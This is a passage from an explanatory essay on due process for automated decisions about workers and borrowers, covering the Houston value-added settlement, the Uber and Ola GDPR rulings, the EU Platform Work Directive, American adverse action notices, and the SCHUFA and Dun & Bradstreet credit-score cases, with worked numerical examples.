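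The district settled in October 2017, before trial. According to the AFT, a national teachers' union, the district agreed to restrict its use of value-added scores, set up a panel that included teachers to advise on evaluations, and pay $237,000 towards the union side's legal costs. The case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because one trial judge allowed the claim to continue but no court made a final finding that Houston had broken the law.

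His reasoning is still useful to designers because it distinguishes a poor measure from one that nobody can check. A district that published its full formula would meet the objection about secrecy even if the formula measured good teaching poorly, and teachers could at least show why the formula was bad. Like the Arkansas officials with the home-care algorithm, Houston's officials could not verify that the program had applied its own rules correctly.

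### Uber, Ola and the symbolic reviewer

European drivers have used the GDPR, which restricts decisions made solely by software. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases. Four drivers challenged Uber's decision to close their accounts for alleged fraud. Six others wanted data from Uber, and three wanted data from Ola Cabs, another ride-hailing company, according to TaxiPoint.

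Uber argued that people had decided to close the accounts. It said that its software flagged possible fraud, a specialised team then investigated, and two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account for good. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021, as De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* explains.

The appeal court wanted evidence that the team had influenced the decisions. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber did not explain how its employees had done so for three of the four drivers. There was also no evidence that an employee had contacted those drivers or given them a chance to respond, and the messages they received did not say what they were accused of. The court therefore treated the three account closures as solely automated. The fourth driver had been told what he was accused of and had spoken to Uber before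 it closed his account, so the court accepted that a person had taken part in that decision.

The court said Uber had not shown that the work of its review team in Kraków was "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Uber could give no examples or figures for cases where the team had talked to a blocked driver before deciding whether to let him back. A company that wants to rely on human review should keep those figures.

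The data cases covered more than dismissal. According to Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees*, the companies had to disclose the information behind drivers' "fraud probability scores" and "earnings profiles", which were used in automated decisions about work and pay. Despite that title, the rulings were about data, not employment status. WageIndicator reports that the information Ola disclosed had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it.

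Uber also could not cite trade secrets to refuse any explanation. The company had to reveal which factors it considered and roughly how much weight each carried, according to the drivers' union ADCU in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply with*. This goes further than the Houston ruling, which would have left the formula secret and stopped the district from using it. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers. It ordered €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

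A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million over events between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that 171 French drivers had complained. The authority found that software had temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud and permanently removed some with persistently low ratings. Uber has appealed. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company denies ever automating permanent removals and says that fraud suspensions were usually brief. It also says that it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, which is relevant to the size of the fine, although each of those drivers lost an income.

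Waldman (2019) argues in *Power, Process, and Automated Decision-Making* that companies will shape any procedural safeguard to serve their own interests, so the law should set standards for the results and have outsiders test the software against them. Uber's two-person rule gives this argument some support, because it sounded impressive and had convinced one court. But the appeal court exposed the rule's weakness by asking for evidence that the procedure worked. Outside tests would help most with faults that affect many drivers, but they would not show whether a particular driver had cheated.

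### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, sets stricter rules for the roughly 43 million people in the EU who find work through apps. For the most serious decisions, the directive removes the GDPR's exceptions for contracts and consent. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or to do anything equally harmful.

When software makes or supports a firing decision, the platform must give the worker written reasons by the day it takes effect. The worker can discuss the decision with a contact person who has the authority to explain it, and can request a review, to which the platform must respond within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or compensate the worker. Platforms must also tell workers how automated systems monitor and judge them, and may not process data about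 their emotional or psychological state.

The word "restrict" matters because a platform can deprive someone of work without dismissing her. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes that case and cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. If the answers are accurate, roughly one in seven of the workers surveyed had been deactivated and later cleared. The survey can't show how common this is among all drivers.

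A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and most governments were late. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had adopted theirs by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten more had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli reported the day before the deadline that Germany and Denmark had not published drafts. Unions fear that some governments will use the new laws to weaken existing worker protections, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026).

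The directive doesn't generally require platforms to pay workers while they wait for a review, a gap Marshall would have noticed. A driver who earns €100 a day, five days a week, could lose €1,000 during a two-week wait.

### American state laws

California's legislature tried to write a similar rule for all employers. Senate Bill 7, which its supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act, would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline, dismiss or deactivate someone. An employer that relied mainly on software would have had to notify the worker and have a person review other evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He objected that its restrictions were too broad and that its notice requirements would apply even to businesses using harmless tools.

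The objection has some force against the notices, since a shop's scheduling program poses little danger to anyone's livelihood. It has much less force against the dismissal rule, which would have applied only when someone was about to lose a job or face discipline.

Other laws regulate some of the same decisions. California's privacy rules on automated decisions will cover dismissals that software decides largely alone. Illinois's notice requirement extends to discipline and discharge, but the state does not require a human to decide. Seattle goes further for app workers. Since January 2025, platforms there have generally had to give 14 days' notice before deactivating a worker, share the records behind the decision and let the worker challenge it before a person. Supporters of SB 7 have kept pressing for similar rules, so an employer should check for newer laws before relying on the veto.

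### One deactivation, step by step

Suppose a ride-hailing platform's software flags a driver who earns €100 a day for taking 12 unusually long routes in two weeks, apparently to raise her fares. In fact, a closed bridge explains nine of the trips, and passengers asked her to make stops on the other three. The table shows what each of Mashaw's models would, by analogy, require of a private platform.

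| | Bureaucratic rationality | Professional treatment | Moral judgment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | The rule on detours and the 12 trips that seem to break it | A call from someone who knows the work, to find out what is going wrong | A clear accusation: that she lengthened trips on purpose to overcharge |
| Evidence | Route records, checked against road closures | The pattern of her driving over months, read by an experienced investigator | Everything the platform will use against her, including passengers' complaints |
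| Reply | A form for correcting the facts of each trip | A conversation about causes and possible remedies | A chance to explain herself and dispute what others say |
| Interim pay | Whatever costs least once her losses from a mistake count too | Other work or support while they sort it out | Full pay, because nobody has yet found her guilty |
| Review | A second check of the records and the rule | A second opinion from another investigator | A new decider who took no part in the accusation |

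Bureaucratic rationality can resolve the bridge trip without involving her, provided the platform checks road closures before it sends the accusation. She needs a hearing for the other three trips, because the records show where she drove but not what the passengers said. That hearing could be a half-hour call. Professional treatment is poorly suited to deciding blame, since the investigator works for her accuser, but it could help if the problem turned out to be poor navigation.

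Innocent drivers may make up a large share of those the software flags. Suppose 500 of 50,000 drivers cheat, and the software catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of honest drivers. It would flag 450 cheats and 495 honest drivers. Hearing all 945 cases for half an hour each would take one person about three months. If the platform paid each flagged driver €100 a day for five days while it investigated, it would spend €472,500, of which €225,000 would go to cheats.

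The platform could instead pay only the drivers it later cleared, which would cost €247,500. But honest drivers would have to live on their savings for the week, and the platform would lose the incentive to hurry that Marshall wanted. Paying everyone costs €94,500 for each working day the platform takes. A cheaper option is to let flagged drivers keep working on fixed-price trips, where a detour earns them nothing.

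### When the employer can't wait

If a passenger reports that her driver is drunk, or a hospital suspects a nurse of stealing opioids from patients, a sensible employer would suspend the worker immediately, before arranging a meeting. The employer needs little evidence to do this because the possible harm is much greater than the lost pay. If a three-day suspension costs €300 in pay and could prevent harm worth €100,000, it is justified once the chance of that harm exceeds 0.3 per cent.

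The same urgency does not justify a dismissal. Suspending a driver protects the app's passengers during the three days as well as dismissing him would, and dismissing him on the spot risks ending an innocent person's livelihood. This is why the Court in *Loudermill* told employers who saw a significant hazard to suspend the employee with pay.

The Court later allowed an exception on pay. In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), a state university had suspended a campus policeman without pay or a prior hearing after police arrested him on a drug charge. The justices accepted this because an arrest and formal charge by outside officials gave some assurance that the suspicion was reasonable. They still required a prompt hearing, and left a lower court to decide whether he had received one. An employer's own fraud score gives no such outside assurance, so by analogy it is a poor reason to stop someone's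 pay.

Employers sometimes have to protect witnesses as well. A platform could tell a driver the date, time and substance of a complaint without naming the passenger who made it, though he may guess who she is. If the details would put her in danger, someone independent of the complaint could question her and give him a summary. He needs enough detail to respond, for example by saying that he wasn't working that night.

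Software can still flag problems, but a person must be available to respond. The directive requires a human to decide on suspensions as well as account closures, and the Dutch fine covers temporary blocks. Uber's appeal may clarify how short an automatic block must be to not count as a serious decision under the GDPR. Whatever the answer, a suspension should lapse after a few days unless a named person has heard the worker, looked at the evidence and decided to extend it. Otherwise a platform could suspend a driver indefinitely without having to call it a dismissal.

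## Credit decisions

Lending is the private decision that comes closest to bureaucratic rationality. A large lender makes the same kind of decision many thousands of times and learns within a few years which borrowers repaid. But it doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. Employers and bail courts have a similar problem with the people they reject or detain. Mashaw's standard applies to lenders, as to other private firms, only by analogy.

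### How a lender scores an applicant

A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to repay. To build one, a statistician takes the records of past borrowers and sorts each fact about them into bands. One band might be card balances below 30 per cent of the limit. The statistician then compares the share of people in each band who repaid. Bands with better repayment earn more points, and a new applicant's score is the sum of the points for her bands. Credit bureaus, the companies that keep files on people's debts, sell scores based on those files. Many lenders also use facts they collect themselves, such as income.

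The lender then needs a pass mark. If *p* is the chance that a borrower defaults, *g* the profit on a loan that she repays and *h* the loss on one that she doesn't, lending is profitable when

(1 − *p*) × *g* > *p* × *h*

or, put another way, when the odds of repayment, (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*, are greater than *h* ÷ *g*. A lender that earns $300 on a good loan and loses $4,500 on a bad one needs odds of at least 15 to 1, which means a default risk of no more than 6.25 per cent. Suppose 200 points on its scale stands for those odds, and every further 20 points doubles them. An applicant with 180 points has odds of 7.5 to 1, or a risk of about 12 per cent, so the lender refuses her.

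This formula leaves out the applicant's loss from a wrongful refusal, which may be far more than $300.

### What an American lender must tell people it refuses

Two federal laws require American lenders to explain a refusal, and a single adverse action notice can satisfy both. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending and requires lenders to give their reasons, under detailed rules called Regulation B. The Fair Credit Reporting Act governs credit bureaus' files.

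| | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Fair Credit Reporting Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When it applies | The lender refuses credit, closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a limit | A credit report contributed to the decision |
| What the lender must disclose | The main specific reasons, or the right to ask for them | The company that supplied the report, and any score used, with the main factors that lowered it |
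| Time limits | Notice within 30 days of a complete application; if the notice gives no reasons, the applicant has 60 days to ask and the lender 30 days to answer | The applicant has 60 days to ask for a free copy of the report |

America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule on what an adverse action notice must contain, and Credit Plainly's *Adverse Action Notice*, a consumer guide, explains the right to a free credit report. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, states in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, that a lender can't substitute the factors that lowered someone's credit score for its own reasons. For example, a credit bureau may have lowered an applicant's score because of late payments, while the lender refused her because her income was too low.

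A lender must give the reasons it actually used, even if they sound odd. If the age of an applicant's car counted against her, the lender has to say so. It doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted, so the letter may say "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. If a program neither approved nor refused her application and an employee then refused it, the reasons must come from both stages.

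If the credit file is wrong, she can dispute it with the bureau for free. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the bureau generally has 30 days to investigate, or up to 45 if she sends more information during that time. It must pass the dispute to the company that supplied the entry, then correct or delete anything it finds wrong or can't verify. If it sides with the company, she can add a short statement to her file. The Act doesn't make the lender reconsider, so she may have to apply again. She might have avoided this by telling a loan officer about the error before the decision, but *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that an automated application may give her no chance to do so.

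The best-known study of errors in credit files is a 2012 Federal Trade Commission report on 1,001 people who checked their files at the three national bureaus with expert help. About a quarter found an error that might matter, and a fifth got at least one file changed. These changes altered a credit score for 13 per cent of participants and moved 5 per cent into a lower-risk band. The study could not count errors that participants did not report because they benefited from them.

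Complaints are a poor substitute for a newer study. In *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*, Berry (2026) reports that the CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024, but that it blames the increase on credit repair firms and social media influencers abusing its complaint system.

### Writing the reasons from a scorecard

Suppose a woman applies for a $5,000 loan and the lender uses this invented scorecard, with a pass mark of 200.

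| Factor | Her record | Her points | Average for applicants who just passed | Average for all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late payments in two years | One | 45 | 60 | 66 |
| Share of card limits in use | 85% | 20 | 45 | 38 |
| Age of oldest account | 2 years | 25 | 35 | 45 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 20% | 45 | 35 | 33 |
| Credit applications in six months | One | 30 | 27 | 28 |
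| Total | | 165 | 202 | 210 |

She is 35 points short. One method the CFPB accepts is to compare her points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. She is 25 points below that average on her cards, 15 on late payments and 10 on the age of her oldest account, and above it on the other two factors. The letter would therefore give three reasons, in this order: share of card limits in use, late payments, and length of credit history.

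The bureau also accepts a comparison with all applicants. By that comparison, she falls short by 21 points for late payments, 20 for the age of her oldest account and 18 for her cards. The same three reasons appear in a different order, and a lender that listed only two might leave out her cards.

That would be unfortunate, because paying down her cards is her best chance of getting the loan. Suppose a clean payment record earns 70 points and using less than 30 per cent of her limits earns 55. Paying down the cards would raise her score to exactly 200. If the late payment was a mistake and the bureau deleted it, her score would be only 190. Under either method, the lender could send her an accurate letter without telling her that paying down the cards would help more.

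### When factors interact

A scorecard deducts the same number of points for a late payment whatever else is in the file. In machine-learning models, the effect of one fact often depends on others, which makes it harder to say which fact caused a refusal.

Suppose a credit model gives an applicant with no problems 220 points. It subtracts 10 for a late payment, 5 for high card balances and 5 for a short credit history, plus another 30 if the applicant has both high balances and a short history. An applicant with all three problems scores 170 and fails.

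If the lender starts with the problem-free applicant and adds one problem at a time, the late payment looks like the main reason, because it lowers the score by 10 points and the others lower it by 5 each. If the lender starts with her actual file and removes one problem at a time, the late payment looks least important. Removing it raises her score only to 180, while reducing her balances or having a longer history would raise it to 205. A letter based on the first method would lead her to fix the wrong problem.

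Shapley values are a popular compromise. They average each problem's effect over every order in which the problems could be added. This assigns 20 points each to the balances and the short history and 10 to the late payment, which add up to the 50 points she lost. The ranking is sensible, but she still wouldn't learn that reducing her balances alone would be enough.

Real models can use hundreds of facts, so lenders often have to estimate such values. In 2022 the bureau warned lenders that explanations produced after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check how accurate those explanations are.

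A lender can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing a model with few interactions, which would let it state its reasons with confidence. If a more complex model prevented 100 more defaults in 100,000 loans, and each default cost $4,500, the lender would give up $4.50 a loan by using the simpler model.

### The bureau's guidance on AI

That warning appeared in a footnote to the CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular about complex algorithms. The bureau said that a lender may not use a model that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that a lender's "lack of understanding of its own methods" was no defence. It argued that having to explain refusals discourages discrimination and helps people correct mistakes. It later issued a second circular on the sample forms that lenders use for these notices.

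The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. NCLC (2025), a consumer advocacy group, counts 67 withdrawn documents in all. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two others relevant to people with errors in their files, one on how to investigate disputes and the other on matching records by name alone. In the CFPB's *Withdrawal of Guidance Documents* (2025), the bureau's head explained that he had prohibited the improper use of guidance.

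The withdrawal had a limited effect on the law because the circular mostly applied Regulation B and its official interpretation, which still require specific and accurate reasons. NCLC explains that lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. But a lender with an opaque model now has less reason to expect the bureau to object.

A larger change came on 22 April 2026, when the bureau published amendments to Regulation B. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the bureau took the position, for the first time in nearly 50 years, that the Act does not cover disparate impact. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. It had already stopped using the doctrine in supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

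The rule took effect on 21 July. It also weakened the ban on discouraging applicants and practically ended for-profit lenders' special programmes for disadvantaged groups, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. None of these three changes removes the duty to give reasons, but reasons can't replace the protections the rule took away. If a lender marks applicants down for short employment, and this excludes far more people of one race than another, the lender can truthfully give "length of employment" as the reason in every letter, and only a comparison between groups would reveal the pattern.

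In November 2026 the Federal Reserve, the central bank, warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued an AI framework for its examiners. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the advocacy group Better Markets complained that the framework ignores the risk of unexplained refusals. The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every refusal that involves AI, as well as independent audits. American law already requires the explanation, so the first demand is mainly about enforcement, but the audits would be a new requirement.

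### SCHUFA and the missing decision-maker

American law requires lenders to explain their credit decisions. In Europe, people have also asked credit agencies to explain their scores, and the agencies have replied that they do not make the decisions.

A German woman, whom the court called OQ, could not get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her her data and delete some entries she considered false. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

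In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. The score also had the significant effect that Article 22 requires, because the German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low.

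The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The ruling closes this gap by requiring SCHUFA, which has the information, to provide the explanation. This fits the argument for dividing responsibility between employers and software vendors according to what each controls.

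But the duty depends on how the agency's customers use its scores. Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that the Court relied on the German court's description of what banks do. If one bank refuses 98 per cent of people with low scores and another refuses 60 per cent after looking at their incomes, the same score may count as a decision at the first bank but only as information at the second. The applicant can't easily tell which kind of bank she has dealt with.

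### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the right to an explanation

The second case began when a phone company refused a woman called CK a mobile contract costing €10 a month, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her too great a risk. When she asked why, the agency sent her information suggesting her credit was very good. It said only that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and claimed anything more was a trade secret.

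An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should get the data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges that produced those values. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check this information.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy this. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The agency also had to explain why the rating it gave the phone company differed from the one it showed her.

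The applicant on the invented scorecard would learn from such an explanation that she would pass if she used less than 30 per cent of her card limits. That is more useful than the American list of reasons. A lender could give her both, so that she could check the records behind the listed reasons and also see from the alternative result what to change.

The Court also ruled that an agency claiming an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access and decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The judge in Houston had to choose between accepting a secret formula and abandoning it. The Court's procedure is better because an independent body can check the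 formula without publishing it. Langenbucher and Bauer, writing on the SAFE Finance Blog, question whether the ruling improves transparency. A short explanation is easier to understand than a formula, but the applicant can't verify it without help.

### What followed in Austria and Germany

Austrian courts have since ruled both for and against fuller disclosure. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that one court applied the ruling and found a credit agency's explanation inadequate, more than six years after the original complaint. But on 11 June 2026 the Supreme Administrative Court held that the general economic statistics an agency feeds into its formula are not personal data on their own. It overturned part of a judgment that had faulted an agency for withholding them, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall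 outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*. Someone whose score fell because of an average still has an interest in knowing that, even though the average is not a fact about one person.

A court in Bremen, Germany, awarded €1,000 to a man whose SCHUFA score had prevented him from renting a home or getting insurance, according to IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules*. Creel and Hellman worry about this kind of exclusion, in which companies in several industries rely on the same score.

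On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice set aside four judgments about SCHUFA's explanations and sent the cases back to Dresden (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026). According to Nicolas's *SCHUFA-Urteil* (2026), the test is whether a company's decision about a contract depends decisively on the score. Hesse's *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (2026) adds that SCHUFA does not have to disclose more for now, but that the court strengthened consumers' position on proof. Journalists disagreed about who had won. Nicolas's headline said the court had sided with the data collectors, while taz's *Urteil des Bundesgerichtshofs* (2026) reported that SCHUFA had to become more transparent.

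The lawsuits concerned an old scoring model that SCHUFA was already replacing. In the commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only when it hurts"), Hubrig (2026) warns that the rulings nevertheless set a dangerous course for the future. The title describes a real problem, because someone who can get an explanation of a score only after it has endangered a contract may correct a mistake in it too late to rent the flat.

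SCHUFA's reforms deal with part of this problem. PwC Legal's *Financial Services* describes a simpler score, shorter storage of negative data, and a free online account showing people their data and score at any time. The shorter storage follows another CJEU ruling from December 2023, which objected to agencies keeping records of discharged debts for too long, as the court's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023) explains.

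### Thin files and machine learning

Even a file with no mistakes may contain too little information. Suppose 100 people have thin files, meaning few accounts or a short history. Half have a 2 per cent risk of default and half have an 18 per cent risk, but nothing in the files separates them. An accurate model gives all of them a 10 per cent risk, and a lender that accepts risks of up to 6.25 per cent refuses everyone. If fuller files had separated the two groups, the lender would have accepted the 50 people with a 2 per cent risk.

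In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that American credit scores predict default less precisely for groups that lenders have historically underserved. Most of the difference came from the limited data in these groups' credit files rather than from how the models used the data. They estimated that making the scores equally precise would roughly halve the gaps in mortgage approval between these groups and others.

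A better algorithm can't recover information that a file doesn't contain, which may help explain why the evidence on machine learning is mixed. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster et al., 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning models on American mortgage data and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately less likely to gain from the newer models. In 2019, however, the CFPB published a more favourable comparison from the online lender Upstart. Upstart's model, which used machine learning and additional data, approved 27 per cent more applicants than a traditional model, with interest rates 16 per cent lower on average. Upstart ran the comparison itself, and the extra data may have helped as much as the algorithm.

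New data is therefore the more promising remedy. A record of rent paid on time could help someone who has never had a credit card. It could also be the kind of proxy the Federal Reserve warned about, so a lender should test its effects on different groups before using it. The applicant also needs to know where the record came from. If another company supplied it in a consumer report, the lender must name that company, but PYMNTS notes that the applicant's rights depend on how the lender obtained the record.

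### Secrecy and gaming

Lenders and credit agencies have two good reasons to keep their formulas private. Rivals could copy a published formula that was expensive to develop, and applicants could use it to raise their scores without becoming any more likely to repay. For example, someone who gets a higher card limit can raise their score by using a smaller share of it, even though they owe the same amount.

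On the invented scale, an applicant with 190 points has a default risk of about 8.6 per cent. If she games the system and raises her score to 205 without changing her risk, the lender accepts her and loses about $114 on average. If a thousand people do this, the lender loses about $114,000 and will probably pass some of that on to honest borrowers.

But much of what applicants could do with the information would also help the lender. Someone who pays off a credit card or stops missing payments usually becomes a better risk. Lenders should therefore be open about factors that people can improve only by becoming safer borrowers, and can be more guarded about factors that are easy to fake.

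Correcting mistakes requires even less disclosure. An applicant can spot somebody else's late payment in her file without knowing how many points it took off her score. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that the state's new law will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan. Colorado's newly adopted rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026).

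A lender that wants to meet Mashaw's standard could send each rejected applicant the data it used, its main reasons and one realistic change that would have altered the result. It should rescore applicants for free if they correct a mistake in the data. A rival could work out a five-factor scorecard from enough of these letters, but would find it much harder to reconstruct a model with hundreds of interacting facts. The lender could keep the full formula private as long as a regulator can inspect it and test whether the letters are true. It would need an employee only when an applicant disputes something its software can't check.
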